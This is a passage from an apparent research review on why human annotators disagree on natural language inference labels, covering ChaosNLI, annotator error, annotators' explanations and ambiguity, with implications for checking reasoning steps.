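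The splits are reproducible, but this alone does not refute the idea of one true answer. Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024), in *More Labels or Cases?*, analysed the SNLI part of ChaosNLI and assumed that every pair has a true label, which readers sometimes mistake for another. The assumption has some basis, since the person who wrote each hypothesis had one label in mind. In their fitted model, a pair whose true label is entailment gets 73% of its votes for entailment, 24% for neutral and 3% for contradiction. A true contradiction gets only 66% for contradiction and 31% for neutral. On some pairs, the model's label therefore differs from the majority's. A pair with 60 votes for neutral and 40 for contradiction is labelled a contradiction, because a truly neutral pair would rarely get so many votes for contradiction and none for entailment.

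This model also produces the same proportions every time a new group votes. However, it fits individual pairs poorly. It assigns entailment both to the parachute pair and to a pair about a boy who sells fruit from a street cart, with the hypothesis that he is a street vendor. Each should then have received about 73 votes for entailment, give or take four or five. They received 50 and 90. One could rescue the single true answer by giving every pair its own rate of confusion, so that half of all readers simply get the parachute pair wrong. But a model that flexible can accommodate any set of votes, so counting votes can no longer decide the matter. (Gruber and colleagues themselves treat the true label as a modelling device and not as a claim about language.)

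### The effects of choosing disputed pairs

Nie and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs they chose for ChaosNLI were all ones whose majority label had exactly three of the five original votes. About 15% of the pairs in the development sets met this condition. In a pilot, they also collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of these labels was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. People therefore disagree somewhat even about pairs that were originally unanimous, but disagreement is much higher in ChaosNLI than it is for a typical pair.

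Selection can also distort the apparent causes of disagreement, as two studies of monotonicity illustrate. Monotonicity describes how a sentence's implications depend on replacing a word with a more general or more specific one. "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", so the position of "dogs" is upward monotone. "No dogs bark" doesn't imply "No animals bark", but it does imply "No puppies bark", so here the position is downward monotone. "Most dogs bark" implies neither "Most animals bark" nor "Most puppies bark". Words like "no", "few", "most" and "only" are common in arguments, so it would be useful to know whether they make people disagree.

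Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to find such words in the hypotheses of all 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. The 555 hypotheses that contained one had higher entropy than the 2,558 that did not (Cliff's delta = 0.284). If one hypothesis is drawn at random from each group, the one with such a word has the higher entropy about 64% of the time.

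Choi reports this result cautiously. A manual check suggested that about one in nine flagged hypotheses contained no relevant word. For instance, the program had flagged "little" in "little children". If these errors fell mostly on the pairs with high disagreement, the true effect could be negligible. The classification also explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in entropy between pairs, so it was of little use for predicting which pairs would divide people.

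In *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026), Choi repeated the comparison on the full development sets, with about 10,000 SNLI pairs and 20,000 MultiNLI pairs. Choi wrote the analysis plan beforehand, but stored it in a self-controlled repository rather than an outside registry. Choi again predicted that hypotheses with these words would produce less agreement, but they produced more agreement in all seven comparisons. The largest effect was 0.059, below the 0.10 that the plan set as the smallest effect of interest. In the main MultiNLI set, 35% of the pairs with five matching labels had such a hypothesis, compared with 31% of those with a three-vote majority.

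An invented example shows how selection can reverse a comparison:

- In class A, every pair gets the same label from 90% of readers.
- In class B, 95% of the pairs get the same label from 99% of readers, and the other 5% split readers evenly between two labels.

Class B is less contentious overall, since five readers will be unanimous on about 91% of its pairs and on only 59% of those in class A. But among pairs on which five readers split three to two, class B looks far more contentious. The class A pairs in this group are still ones on which 90% of readers in general agree, and they happened to draw two dissenters. Nearly all of the class B pairs in the group are ones on which readers in general are evenly divided.

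Choi considers selection the leading explanation for the failed replication, but there may be others. The first study pooled SNLI and MultiNLI, and the SNLI pairs had lower entropy and fewer of the words in question, which inflated the contrast. Within MultiNLI alone, the effect for downward hypotheses was only 0.11. The two studies also measured disagreement differently, one with 100 labels per pair and the other with five, though Choi points out that a coarser measure should shrink an effect, not reverse it. Whatever the explanation, a developer should not use results from ChaosNLI to decide which kinds of steps checkers will disagree on unless the results also hold for pairs that nobody selected for disagreement.

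### Careless workers

The disagreements may reflect inattention, since much of this evidence comes from people who work fast for little pay. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid 30 cents for 20 ratings, and the median worker on ChaosNLI spent 10 to 13 seconds on each pair.

Nie and colleagues took precautions against carelessness. Workers had to answer five easy questions correctly before they could start, and about 40% failed. After some practice pairs, roughly one question in ten was a hidden test with a known answer. The researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75%, which removed 14% of workers. The average accuracy of those who continued levelled off at about 92%. At that rate, carelessness would produce about eight wrong labels in every hundred. It could explain the seven dissenters on the headphones pair, but only a small share of the fifty on the parachute pair.

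People with more training and more time also disagree. In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues worked with nine graduate students in computer science and linguistics, who had no deadline pressure or financial motive. The researchers chose 100 sentence pairs, expecting half to be clear and half controversial. Three groups of three students labelled the same pairs under different guidelines. In one controversial pair, the premise was that a woman is making a clay pot and the hypothesis was that an artist is sculpting with clay, which raises the question of whether everyone who makes something from clay is an artist.

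| Guidelines | Agreement on clear pairs | Agreement on controversial pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI's original instructions | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Improved guidelines | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| Definitions of the labels only | 50.8 | 38.9 |

Better guidelines increased agreement on both kinds of pair, and the group with almost no guidance agreed least on both. But under every set of guidelines, the students agreed less on the controversial pairs. With three people in each group, the exact figures mean little, but the pattern fits the crowd data, and the usual suspicions about paid piecework don't apply to these students. The experiment is also evidence against letting checkers judge as they please, since better guidelines prevented some of the disagreement.

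### Asking annotators to judge their labels again

Trained people make mistakes too. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators review their own work to separate mistakes from differences in reading. The annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, chose more than one label where they saw fit, and wrote a sentence to explain each choice. This took each of them about 26 hours.

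At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They may not have remembered which were their own. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and both stood by that label. One chose entailment, apparently after misreading the price, and later rejected the label. The fourth chose contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars, and later rejected that label too. Under the researchers' rule, neutral is the only valid label, although two of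 the other annotators found the explanation for contradiction acceptable.

Across the 500 pairs, the results were as follows. A label counts once per pair, however many annotators chose it.

| Labels kept | Number | Average per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those that an annotator who chose them still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
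| Those that at least two of the other three accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By the annotators' own judgment, then, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, or about 15%, and 38% of the pairs had at least one. If every pair had exactly one defensible label, the average would be 1.00 per pair. The annotators began with 0.76 more than that, kept 0.50 after reviewing their own work, and would have kept 0.28 if their colleagues had decided. On these pairs, error therefore accounts for roughly a third of the surplus labels by the first test and nearly two thirds by the second. The rest survived review. (The rise in alpha is less informative, because removing labels that people reject is bound to raise agreement.)

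Neither test detects error perfectly. An annotator who withdraws a label after reading a colleague's explanation may have noticed a mistake or just deferred. One who misreads a sentence the same way twice will confirm the mistake, and the procedure will count it as a legitimate difference. The pairs also come from ChaosNLI, so they are unusually contentious. Even so, the annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations. If checkers are about as consistent on disputed steps, a developer should expect each of them to reject roughly one in nine of their own verdicts on a second look.

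The judges in the second round also differed from one another. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much acceptance depended on the sentence pair, the writer of the explanation and the judge. The typical acceptance rate was about 90%. The writer hardly mattered, but the judge mattered slightly more than the pair. The estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76% of typical explanations, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept about 97%. Some judges also accepted particular colleagues' explanations more readily than their general strictness would predict. All these estimates are rough because there were only four judges.

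Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found lasting habits in the first round as well. One annotator chose neutral more often than the others did, and another chose contradiction most. A program could identify which of the four annotators had written a single label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its accuracy rose to 96% when it combined 50 examples from the same person. Some of this success must come from writing style, since the explanations differed in length and phrasing. It is therefore weaker evidence of stable differences in judgment than Chew and colleagues' results.

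Some of these lasting differences may come from how much certainty each checker requires rather than how they read the sentences. Asking each checker about more steps won't remove such a difference, because a strict checker will be just as strict on the additional steps. A developer can detect it only if several checkers judge the same steps.

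## The reasons annotators give for their labels

Annotators' labels show whether they disagree but not why. Annotators can give similar reasons for different labels, or different reasons for the same label. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each.

In one example, the premise is that a woman is preparing dinner, and the hypothesis is that she is making dessert. Two annotators point out that the premise doesn't mention dessert. One chooses neutral because nothing rules dessert out, and the other chooses contradiction because dessert is a different kind of food. In another example, the premise is that a man in an Alaska sweatshirt is standing behind a counter, and the hypothesis is that he is wearing a tank top. Both annotators choose contradiction, but one thinks nobody wears both garments at once and the other thinks Alaska is too cold for tank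 tops. If the premise added that the day was hot, only the first annotator's reason would still hold.

### Ten sources of disagreement

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Nan-Jiang Jiang and Marie-Catherine de Marneffe sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. They examined 450 of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and 60 other pairs for which no label had a majority of the original five votes. The categories fall into three classes, depending on whether the disagreement comes from the sentences, the instructions or the annotators' habits. The last column gives the number of ChaosNLI pairs in each category, and a pair can belong to several.

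| Class | Category | What the label depends on | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence meaning | Probabilistic enrichment | Whether to draw a likely but unstated inference | 165 |
| | Lexical | What a particular word means or covers | 124 |
| | Implicature | Whether to count what a sentence only suggests | 24 |
| | Imperfection | How to read a typo or a fragment | 22 |
| | Presupposition | Whether to count what the premise takes for granted | 12 |
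| Guidelines | Coreference | Whether both sentences concern the same people or events | 75 |
| | Interrogative hypothesis | How to judge a question as true or false | 15 |
| | Temporal reference | The time at which to judge the hypothesis | 12 |
| Annotator behaviour | Accommodating minimally added content | Whether to overlook a small addition | 51 |
| | High overlap | Whether shared wording is enough for entailment | 8 |

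Of these 508 assignments, 68% are to sentence meaning, 20% to guidelines and 12% to annotator behaviour. (As with other results from ChaosNLI, the shares may differ in ordinary text.)

In an example of the first class, someone says "It's absurd but I can't help it" and Sir James nods. The hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. A nod usually signals agreement, and 63 of 100 annotators chose entailment, while 35 chose neutral. In an example of the second class, the premise says that Nur Jahan's father served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the hypothesis says that her husband did. This is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same Prime Minister, but the two men could also have served at different times.

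In the third class, one premise is that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty. The hypothesis repeats this and adds "said the report". There is no report in the premise, but 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment. Only 7 did so when a hypothesis about renting windsurfing equipment added "all year round". Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people accept an addition more easily if it is not the main point of the sentence. For step checking, the 97 votes are more worrying than an even split, because a second checker would probably make the same allowance and nobody would notice the unsupported addition.

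### What better instructions could change

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) argue in *From Disagreement to Understanding* that clearer instructions can usually remove disagreements in the guidelines class but not those that arise from the sentences themselves. In the third class, they think that accepting a small addition reflects a real difference in how people read, but that choosing entailment because the wording overlaps is more likely a mistake.

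Some cases in the guidelines class are easy. A rule that both sentences concern the same people and events would settle the example about the prime minister. Questions should rarely cause problems for a step checker, since a step's conclusion is normally a statement. But the rule about shared events doesn't always help. One premise says that magnet schools "unfortunately" began to undo desegregation in Charlotte, and the hypothesis says that desegregation was ending "thanks to" the schools. Annotators cast 81 votes for entailment, 6 for neutral and 13 for contradiction. They can agree that both sentences describe the same event and still disagree about whether the writer's regret matters.

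Instructions may also reduce disagreement in the sentence-meaning class more than Jayaweera and Dorr allow. Labels in its largest category, probabilistic enrichment, depend heavily on whether annotators use the strict standard or the typical-reader standard. Under the strict standard, the answer about Sir James is neutral, because people sometimes nod without agreeing. His nod is still ambiguous, but annotators know how to label an inference that is only likely. When a word has two senses, however, no general instruction can establish which one the writer meant, so the writer has to rephrase the sentence.

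Neither paper tested new instructions, and the improved guidelines that Kalouli and colleagues tried barely helped with controversial pairs.

### Annotators who explain their own labels

Jiang and de Marneffe inferred the causes of disagreement from the sentences and the annotators' labels, without asking the annotators for their reasons. For *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked 48 native English speakers to label 122 MultiNLI pairs, 110 of them from the earlier study, and to explain every label they chose. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, has at least ten responses per pair and 1,415 explanations. The explanations are "ecologically valid" in that each comes from the person who chose the label.

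One of the researchers then assigned each pair to categories based on its explanations. The causes were broadly the same as before, but often applied to different pairs. Agreement with the linguists' original categories was low, with an alpha of 0.30, compared with 0.69 between the two linguists in the earlier study. Some of the gap may be because Jiang and colleagues replaced the two categories about annotator behaviour with a new one. Still, experts who look only at a disputed pair seem to be poor at guessing why other people disagree about it.

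The new category covers annotators who judge different parts of the hypothesis. In one premise, most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators asked whether the following was large. One thought "most pundits" was enough to show that it was, and another objected that there might be only three pundits. Others took the size for granted and asked whether air strikes were the reason for it. Linguists use the term "question under discussion" for the question that a sentence is taken to answer. Annotators differed over this question on 28 of the 122 pairs. A prover could avoid some of these disputes by putting the claim about size and the claim about the reason in separate steps.

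The explanations also showed that annotators who chose the same label sometimes had different reasons. In one pair, a speaker says he is sick of winter, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". Two annotators chose contradiction. One noted that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, while the other inferred that someone who hates winter because everything looks dead probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found 16 such cases, equal to about 13% of the number of pairs.

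Explanations can also reveal plain errors. In six responses, spread over three of the pairs, the explanation showed that the annotator had misread a sentence. The true number may be higher, because an explanation reveals a misreading only if the annotator mentions the misread detail.

### Eight kinds of reasoning

Jiang and de Marneffe's categories describe features of a sentence pair that can lead people to disagree. *LiTEx* (2025), an earlier paper by five of the six researchers who wrote *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, instead classifies the reasoning in each explanation. Six of its eight categories cover reasoning from the text, and the other two cover world knowledge.

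| Kind of reasoning | What the explanation relies on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coreference | Two phrases refer to the same thing | The person biking is the naked man. |
| Syntactic | The hypothesis rearranges the premise | The second sentence rephrases the first. |
| Semantic | Word meanings | A plaid hat is a kind of hat. |
| Pragmatic | What the wording implies beyond its literal content | A girl who takes off her shoes is barefoot. |
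| Absence of mention | The premise is silent | There is nothing about a lake. |
| Logical structure conflict | Two claims exclude each other | Three is not two. |
| Factual knowledge | Common facts | Not all houses have swimming pools. |
| Inferential knowledge | Norms, customs and likely causes | A blue dress doesn't make someone a flower girl. |

The researchers applied the scheme to 1,002 SNLI pairs, each with three explanations. On a separate set of 201 explanations, two coders agreed with a kappa of 0.862, but some boundaries between categories are debatable. The barefoot example, in which the girl may be wearing socks, could as easily count as knowledge of the world.

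Although all three explanations of a pair were for the same label, 61% of the pairs had explanations in more than one category. The share was 78% for entailments, 57% for contradictions and 48% for neutral pairs. These figures are far above LiveNLI's 13%, partly because Jiang and colleagues counted only explanations that were very different, while any difference in category counts here. The coders also split long explanations that contained several inferences, so some of the variety comes from one person giving more than one reason.

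### Agreement in labels and in reasoning

Hong and colleagues then used the eight categories to study people who chose different labels. They classified 1,404 explanations from LiveNLI and 1,933 from VariErr, the dataset whose annotators later reviewed their own work. A second coder classified 100 explanations from each, and agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.828 for LiveNLI and 0.792 for VariErr.

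To compare people on the same material, they chose four annotators from each dataset. Two of the four from LiveNLI show that annotators can use each label at similar rates but reason differently. One chose entailment, neutral and contradiction 40%, 26% and 34% of the time, and the other 41%, 28% and 30%. But the first relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, and the second in 16%.

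For each sentence pair, Hong and colleagues measured how far the four annotators agreed in three respects:

- **Labels:** how the four votes divided.
- **Reasoning:** the share of the six possible pairings of explanations in which both had the same category.
- **Wording and meaning:** several measures of textual similarity, including cosine similarity. For this, a program represents each explanation as a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and compares the lists.

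The averages were as follows, with cosine similarity in percent.

| Division of labels | Same reasoning, VariErr | Cosine, VariErr | Same reasoning, LiveNLI | Cosine, LiveNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–0 | 0.76 | 52.9 | 0.62 | 58.1 |
| 3–1 | 0.60 | 52.8 | 0.56 | 54.5 |
| 2–2 | 0.56 | 49.2 | 0.60 | 55.3 |
| 2–1–1 | 0.50 | 48.2 | 0.54 | 53.6 |

Hong and colleagues tentatively conclude that shared reasoning tracks the similarity of explanations better than shared labels do. In VariErr, all three measures rank the rows in the same order, so the data can't show which tracks similarity better. The conclusion therefore rests on the middle rows of LiveNLI, where both shared reasoning and cosine similarity are slightly higher for 2–2 splits than for 3–1 splits. These rows contain only 27 and 40 sentence pairs, and their similarity differs by less than one percentage point. Single-word overlap,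 another of the measures, ranks the two rows the other way round.

*LiTEx* offers somewhat better support, because all explanations of a pair had the same label, and their similarity still fell as the number of categories rose. But a coder assigns the category by reading the explanation, and the program computes similarity from the same words. The two would therefore probably be related however the annotator had reasoned.

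In a second analysis, pairs of annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label, but pairs who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reason. Riedler and colleagues found a similar asymmetry within individuals in their experiment with captions and photographs. For hypotheses on which the pattern of disagreement had changed, they compared 850 explanations written for a caption with the same person's explanation for the photograph. In 414 cases, the person changed both the label and the reason. Only a few people changed the label but kept the reason. Of the 391 cases where the label stayed the same, the reason changed in 157 (40%).

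### Where two labels part

One pair that Hong and colleagues discuss illustrates the method. In the premise, an author begins with some hunches about what can go wrong in agency management and what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Two LiveNLI annotators responded as follows.

| Annotator | Explanation, in paraphrase | Kind of reasoning | Label |
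| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1 | The premise gives no information on whether the hunches are plausible, so the hypothesis could be true or false. | Absence of mention | Neutral |
| w8 | The premise doesn't state that the hunches were unrealistic. | Absence of mention | Contradiction |

Both annotators note that the premise contains no evaluation of the hunches. The first leaves open whether the hypothesis is true or false, while the second apparently treats an unsupported claim as false. If so, a clearer definition of "contradiction" would have prevented the disagreement. Asking only whether the hypothesis follows from the premise would also have prevented it, because both annotators would have answered no.

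A third annotator, w4, also chose contradiction, arguing that someone who plans to write about a subject probably knows enough to have realistic hunches. Annotator w8 may have assumed this too and written only that nothing in the premise counted against it. If so, w1 and w8 reasoned differently, and their shared category is misleading. The dessert example has a similar weakness. The annotator who chose contradiction mentioned that the premise lacked the information but also claimed that dessert and dinner are different foods, and the scheme allows only one category per explanation.

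### Whether the reason came before the label

A 2025 version of the paper, by Hong and colleagues, states as a working assumption that annotators first reason about the sentences and then pick a label. Someone might instead pick a label on a quick impression and look for a justification afterwards. The form for LiveNLI asked for the label first and the explanation second, which is compatible with either order. The asymmetry in Riedler and colleagues' data doesn't show which order annotators follow, because anyone who changes a label has to write an explanation that fits the new label.

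The explanations used in *LiTEx* are even weaker evidence, because their writers were defending labels that other people had already chosen. *LiTEx* also acknowledges that its categories miss reasoning that people leave unstated. An early LiveNLI paper, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), cites evidence that people are biased against explanations for labels they disagree with.

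Instructions shape explanations as well. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) reproduces instructions that required annotators to build their explanation from words they had highlighted. The LiveNLI instructions called for new information and discouraged the formula "Just because X doesn't mean Y". An annotator who had only noticed that the premise lacked the relevant information had to find something more to say, and may have added background knowledge that played no part in the choice.

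A more direct test would change the fact that supposedly led to the label. Suppose the premise about the hunches added that the author knew nothing about management. If w8 treats every unsupported claim as false, the label should stay the same, because the premise still doesn't state that the hunches were unrealistic. The label should change if w8 was assuming a competent author.

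## Ambiguous words, sentence structure and reference

A word or sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, or readings. Two annotators may choose different labels because they read the premise differently. To test this, a researcher can rewrite the premise once for each reading and label each new pair. If each version gets a clear label and the labels differ, the ambiguity could explain the disagreement. The test doesn't work for a word like "tall", which has one meaning but no sharp boundary, because there are no separate readings to write out.

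### Four kinds of ambiguity

| Kind | Premise | Hypothesis | Reading that gives entailment | Reading that gives neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word with two senses | There is a bat in the garage. | There is an animal in the garage. | The bat is a flying mammal. | The bat is for hitting balls. |
| Attachment | The man saw the woman with the telescope. | The woman had a telescope. | She had the telescope. | He looked through the telescope. |
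| Quantifier scope | Every student read a book. | There is a book that every student read. | They all read the same book. | Each read some book, perhaps a different one. |
| Unclear reference | Anna told Susan to look out of the window. She saw that the rain had stopped. | Susan saw that the rain had stopped. | "She" is Susan. | "She" is Anna. |

In the second example, "with the telescope" can attach to "saw" or to "the woman". *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) points out that every sentence of this form has both structures, even "The man saw the woman with the dress". Readers of that sentence ignore the structure that attaches the phrase to "saw", because nobody uses a dress to see. According to the reading-time research the paper cites, people generally prefer to attach the phrase to the verb, and they slow down when that makes no sense. Attaching "with the telescope"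 to "saw" does make sense, so nothing prompts a reader to look for the other structure.

The two readings of the third example are easier to compare in logical notation:

(a) ∃y (book(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → read(x, y)))

(b) ∀x (student(x) → ∃y (book(y) ∧ read(x, y)))

Reading (a) requires the same book for every student, while (b) lets the book vary from student to student, so (a) entails (b) but not the reverse. When the sentence is a premise, a checker who can't tell which reading the writer meant can safely use (b), because whatever follows from (b) also follows from (a). When the sentence is a conclusion, the checker can safely require (a). Neither sense of "bat" entails the other, so the checker has to test the step under both.

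People can disagree about who a pronoun refers to even when the context favours one person. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025), the source of the example about Anna and Susan, compared language models with people's judgments from an earlier dataset. People had five options, from "definitely" the first person through "mostly ambiguous" to "definitely" the second. On sentences written to favour one person, such as "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question," only 51% of answers were "definitely" the favoured person. Including the "probably" answers raises the share to 77%, and the rest called the pronoun ambiguous or picked the other person. A prover can easily avoid this problem by repeating the name.

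### Separating the readings in AmbiEnt

Many ambiguities don't affect the label. For example, "The man saw a woman" follows from the telescope sentence under either reading. Listing every reading would also be impractical. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a collection of analysed sentences in which 5% have at least 650,000 analyses each when every possible order of quantifiers is counted. Liu, Wu and colleagues therefore counted a pair as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different labels. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs.

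The researchers wrote 142 of these pairs or took them from textbooks and older datasets. For the rest, they started from pairs on which two earlier annotators had disagreed, had a language model write similar ones, and kept those on which a classifier gave at least a 5% probability to more than one label. Two of 37 linguistics students then examined each pair. The students chose every label that fitted and, if there were several, rewrote the ambiguous sentence once for each label. One of the researchers merged the two sets of answers and sometimes added a reading that both students had missed.

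Liu and colleagues then tested whether the readings explain disagreement. Nine crowd workers labelled each ambiguous pair in the usual way, choosing one label each. Next they saw the ambiguous sentence without the rest of the pair and marked which of three candidate interpretations were possible. One candidate was usually a distractor, made by translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. Finally, the workers labelled the pair again with each candidate in place of the original sentence. Here are three of the pairs, with E, N and C for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

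| Premise | Hypothesis | Votes on the original | Votes on each reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The novel has been banned in many schools because of its explicit language. | The novel has not been banned in many schools. | 4 N, 5 C | Many schools have not banned it: 9 N. It is false that many schools have banned it: 9 C. |
| It is currently March, and they plan to schedule their wedding for next December. | They plan to schedule their wedding for next year. | 3 E, 2 N, 4 C | December of next year: 9 E. The coming December: 9 C. |
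| John and Anna are married. | John and Anna are not a couple. | 5 N, 4 C | Both are married: 7 N, 2 E. Married to each other: 9 C. |

Fleiss's kappa for the ambiguous pairs rose from 0.12 on the originals to 0.67 on the rewritten versions. That is close to the 0.7 for ordinary SNLI pairs, so about the usual amount of disagreement remained once the ambiguity was removed. In the last row, for example, two workers apparently took "both married" to suggest that John and Anna are married to other people, which is an implicature of the rewrite itself.

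The rise is large, but the experiment used only pairs for which linguists had already found at least two labels, so disagreement was bound to be high. The workers also saw the readings side by side before they labelled the rewrites, which may have drawn their attention to the intended contrast. The result therefore shows that separate readings can account for most of the disagreement on ambiguous pairs, but not how common such pairs are. Even in AmbiEnt, where nearly all the material went through a filter meant to find ambiguity, only 35.2% of pairs had more than one label.

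### Sentences that may describe different events

A pair can be ambiguous even if each sentence is clear, because the reader has to decide whether both describe the same situation. SNLI contains the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators chose contradiction. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) observe in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that this label is right only if both sentences are about the same road at the same time. Otherwise the label should be neutral. The annotators agreed because they shared a convention that the sentences don't state.

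Programs trained on such labels learn the convention too, and it leads them to make errors when they compare a claim with text about something else. To measure this, Chen and colleagues built RefNLI, a set of 1,143 pairs. The hypotheses are claims from two fact-checking datasets, and the premises are sentences that a search program retrieved from Wikipedia. The researchers labelled the pairs themselves and added a fourth label, "ambiguous", for pairs where the reference is unclear and settling it could change the answer. In one premise, "he" made his debut as a director in 2009, and the claim is that Sabbir Khan made his in 2001. The premise contradicts the claim if "he" is Khan, and otherwise has no bearing on it. The researchers labelled 905 pairs neutral, 135 ambiguous, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments.

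The paper reports that over 80% of contradiction verdicts and over 50% of entailment verdicts were false. These are shares of the programs' verdicts, not of all pairs, and they vary with the program:

| Program | False among its contradictions | False among its entailments | Neutral pairs it got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-large, trained on five NLI datasets | 84% | 74% | 46% |
| T5-large, range over all training mixtures | 78–94% | 37–87% | 28–78% |
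| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, given eight examples | 63% | 43% | 10% |

The sampling made high error rates likely. Every premise came from a Wikipedia page other than the correct one, and Chen and colleagues kept only pairs that another program had labelled entailment or contradiction. The set therefore consists largely of that program's mistakes, which similar programs will tend to repeat. T5-large and Gemini 1.0 Ultra are also old by now. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that a program trained only on pairs of sentences that share a context is poor at noticing when two sentences don't share one.

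Chen and colleagues think the same assumption explains part of the disagreement among people. The ChaosNLI annotators were not explicitly told to assume a shared context. Those who assumed one anyway would choose contradiction for a pair like the race car example, and the others would choose neutral. The researchers found ambiguous reference in about 47% of the 500 SNLI pairs and 46% of the 500 MultiNLI pairs they examined from ChaosNLI. The majority label was more often neutral when the reference was ambiguous.

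That fits the explanation, but their main statistical evidence doesn't. For each pair of labels, they correlated the number of votes each label received across items, treating −1 as perfect agreement on the distinction between the two. They conclude that people separate contradiction from neutral better when the reference is clear. But the correlations they print for SNLI are −0.23 for clear reference and −0.61 for ambiguous reference, so by their measure people separate the two labels better when the reference is ambiguous. The MultiNLI correlations show the same pattern. The measure is unsuitable in any case. If three items split 40–60, 50–50 and 60–40 between contradiction and neutral, the correlation is −1, although annotators are divided on every item.

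Individual pairs don't settle the question either. Gruber and colleagues list one from ChaosNLI in which the premise describes a woman holding a child in a purple shirt and the hypothesis is that the woman is asleep at home. It received 46 votes for contradiction, 53 for neutral and 1 for entailment. Some of the 53 annotators who chose neutral may have taken the sentences to describe different moments. Others may have assumed a single moment but thought that a woman can fall asleep at home with a child in her arms. Asking annotators whether they pictured one event or two would separate these groups.

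A step checker can reasonably assume by default that the sentences within one argument share a context, since they are normally about the same things. This assumption is riskier when a step cites outside evidence, as the pairs in RefNLI do. In those cases, the writer should identify the person, place or date so that the checker doesn't have to assume it.

### The proposal to detect ambiguity first

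Jayaweera and Dorr argue that ambiguity should be dealt with before anyone labels the inference. Their procedure has four stages:

1. Decide whether the pair is ambiguous.
2. Identify the kind of ambiguity.
3. Write a version of the pair for each reading.
4. Label each version.

They give ambiguity this priority because it lies in the text, so one can look for it without knowing who the annotators were or what instructions they had. The paper reports no experiment, but AmbiEnt supports the last two stages, because people mostly agreed once somebody had written out the readings.

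The first stage depends on what counts as ambiguity, which Jayaweera and Dorr define broadly to include implicature, presposition and inferences that are merely plausible. In one of their examples, the premise is that John likes Mary and the hypothesis is that John doesn't know her. They would normally expect the label "contradiction", but "neutral" is possible if John admires her from afar, as one might admire a celebrity. Spelling out the second reading requires adding a fact about John and Mary, and "likes" arguably means the same thing in both readings. If a pair is ambiguous whenever a missing fact could change its label, nearly every neutral pair is ambiguous.

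How much disagreement ambiguity can explain also depends on how ambiguity is defined. In Jiang and de Marneffe's count of the causes of disagreement in ChaosNLI, word meaning accounts for 24% and unclear reference for 15%, or 39% together. This is a generous count of true ambiguity because the word-meaning group includes words with unclear boundaries, although the scheme has no category for attachment or scope. Under Jayaweera and Dorr's broad definition, the share is 68%, or 83% if unclear reference is included. They treat unclear reference as a gap in the guidelines in one part of their paper and as a kind of ambiguity in another.

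AmbiEnt has a similar mixture. In a sample of 100 ambiguous pairs, Liu and colleagues classed 20.0% as lexical, 8.6% as syntactic, 7.6% as scopal and 2.9% as coreference, again 39% in total. The largest group, at 44.8%, was pragmatic and includes "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", where the speaker may be worried that it happened or sorry to report that it did.

Ambiguity in the narrow sense therefore seems to cause a large minority of disputes over inferences. These percentages count causes or pairs, not votes, so they don't show how many dissenting labels would disappear if the ambiguity were removed. In most of the other cases, someone has to decide which standard to apply or how much knowledge to add, and rewriting a sentence doesn't settle that.

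### Whether readers notice a second reading

Jayaweera and Dorr's first stage also requires someone to notice the ambiguity. *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity* distinguishes between a sentence having several readings and a listener noticing more than one. Listeners do notice more than one in jokes and in textbook examples like "They saw her duck", which are meant to have two readings, but the ambiguity in an argument's steps is not obvious in this way.

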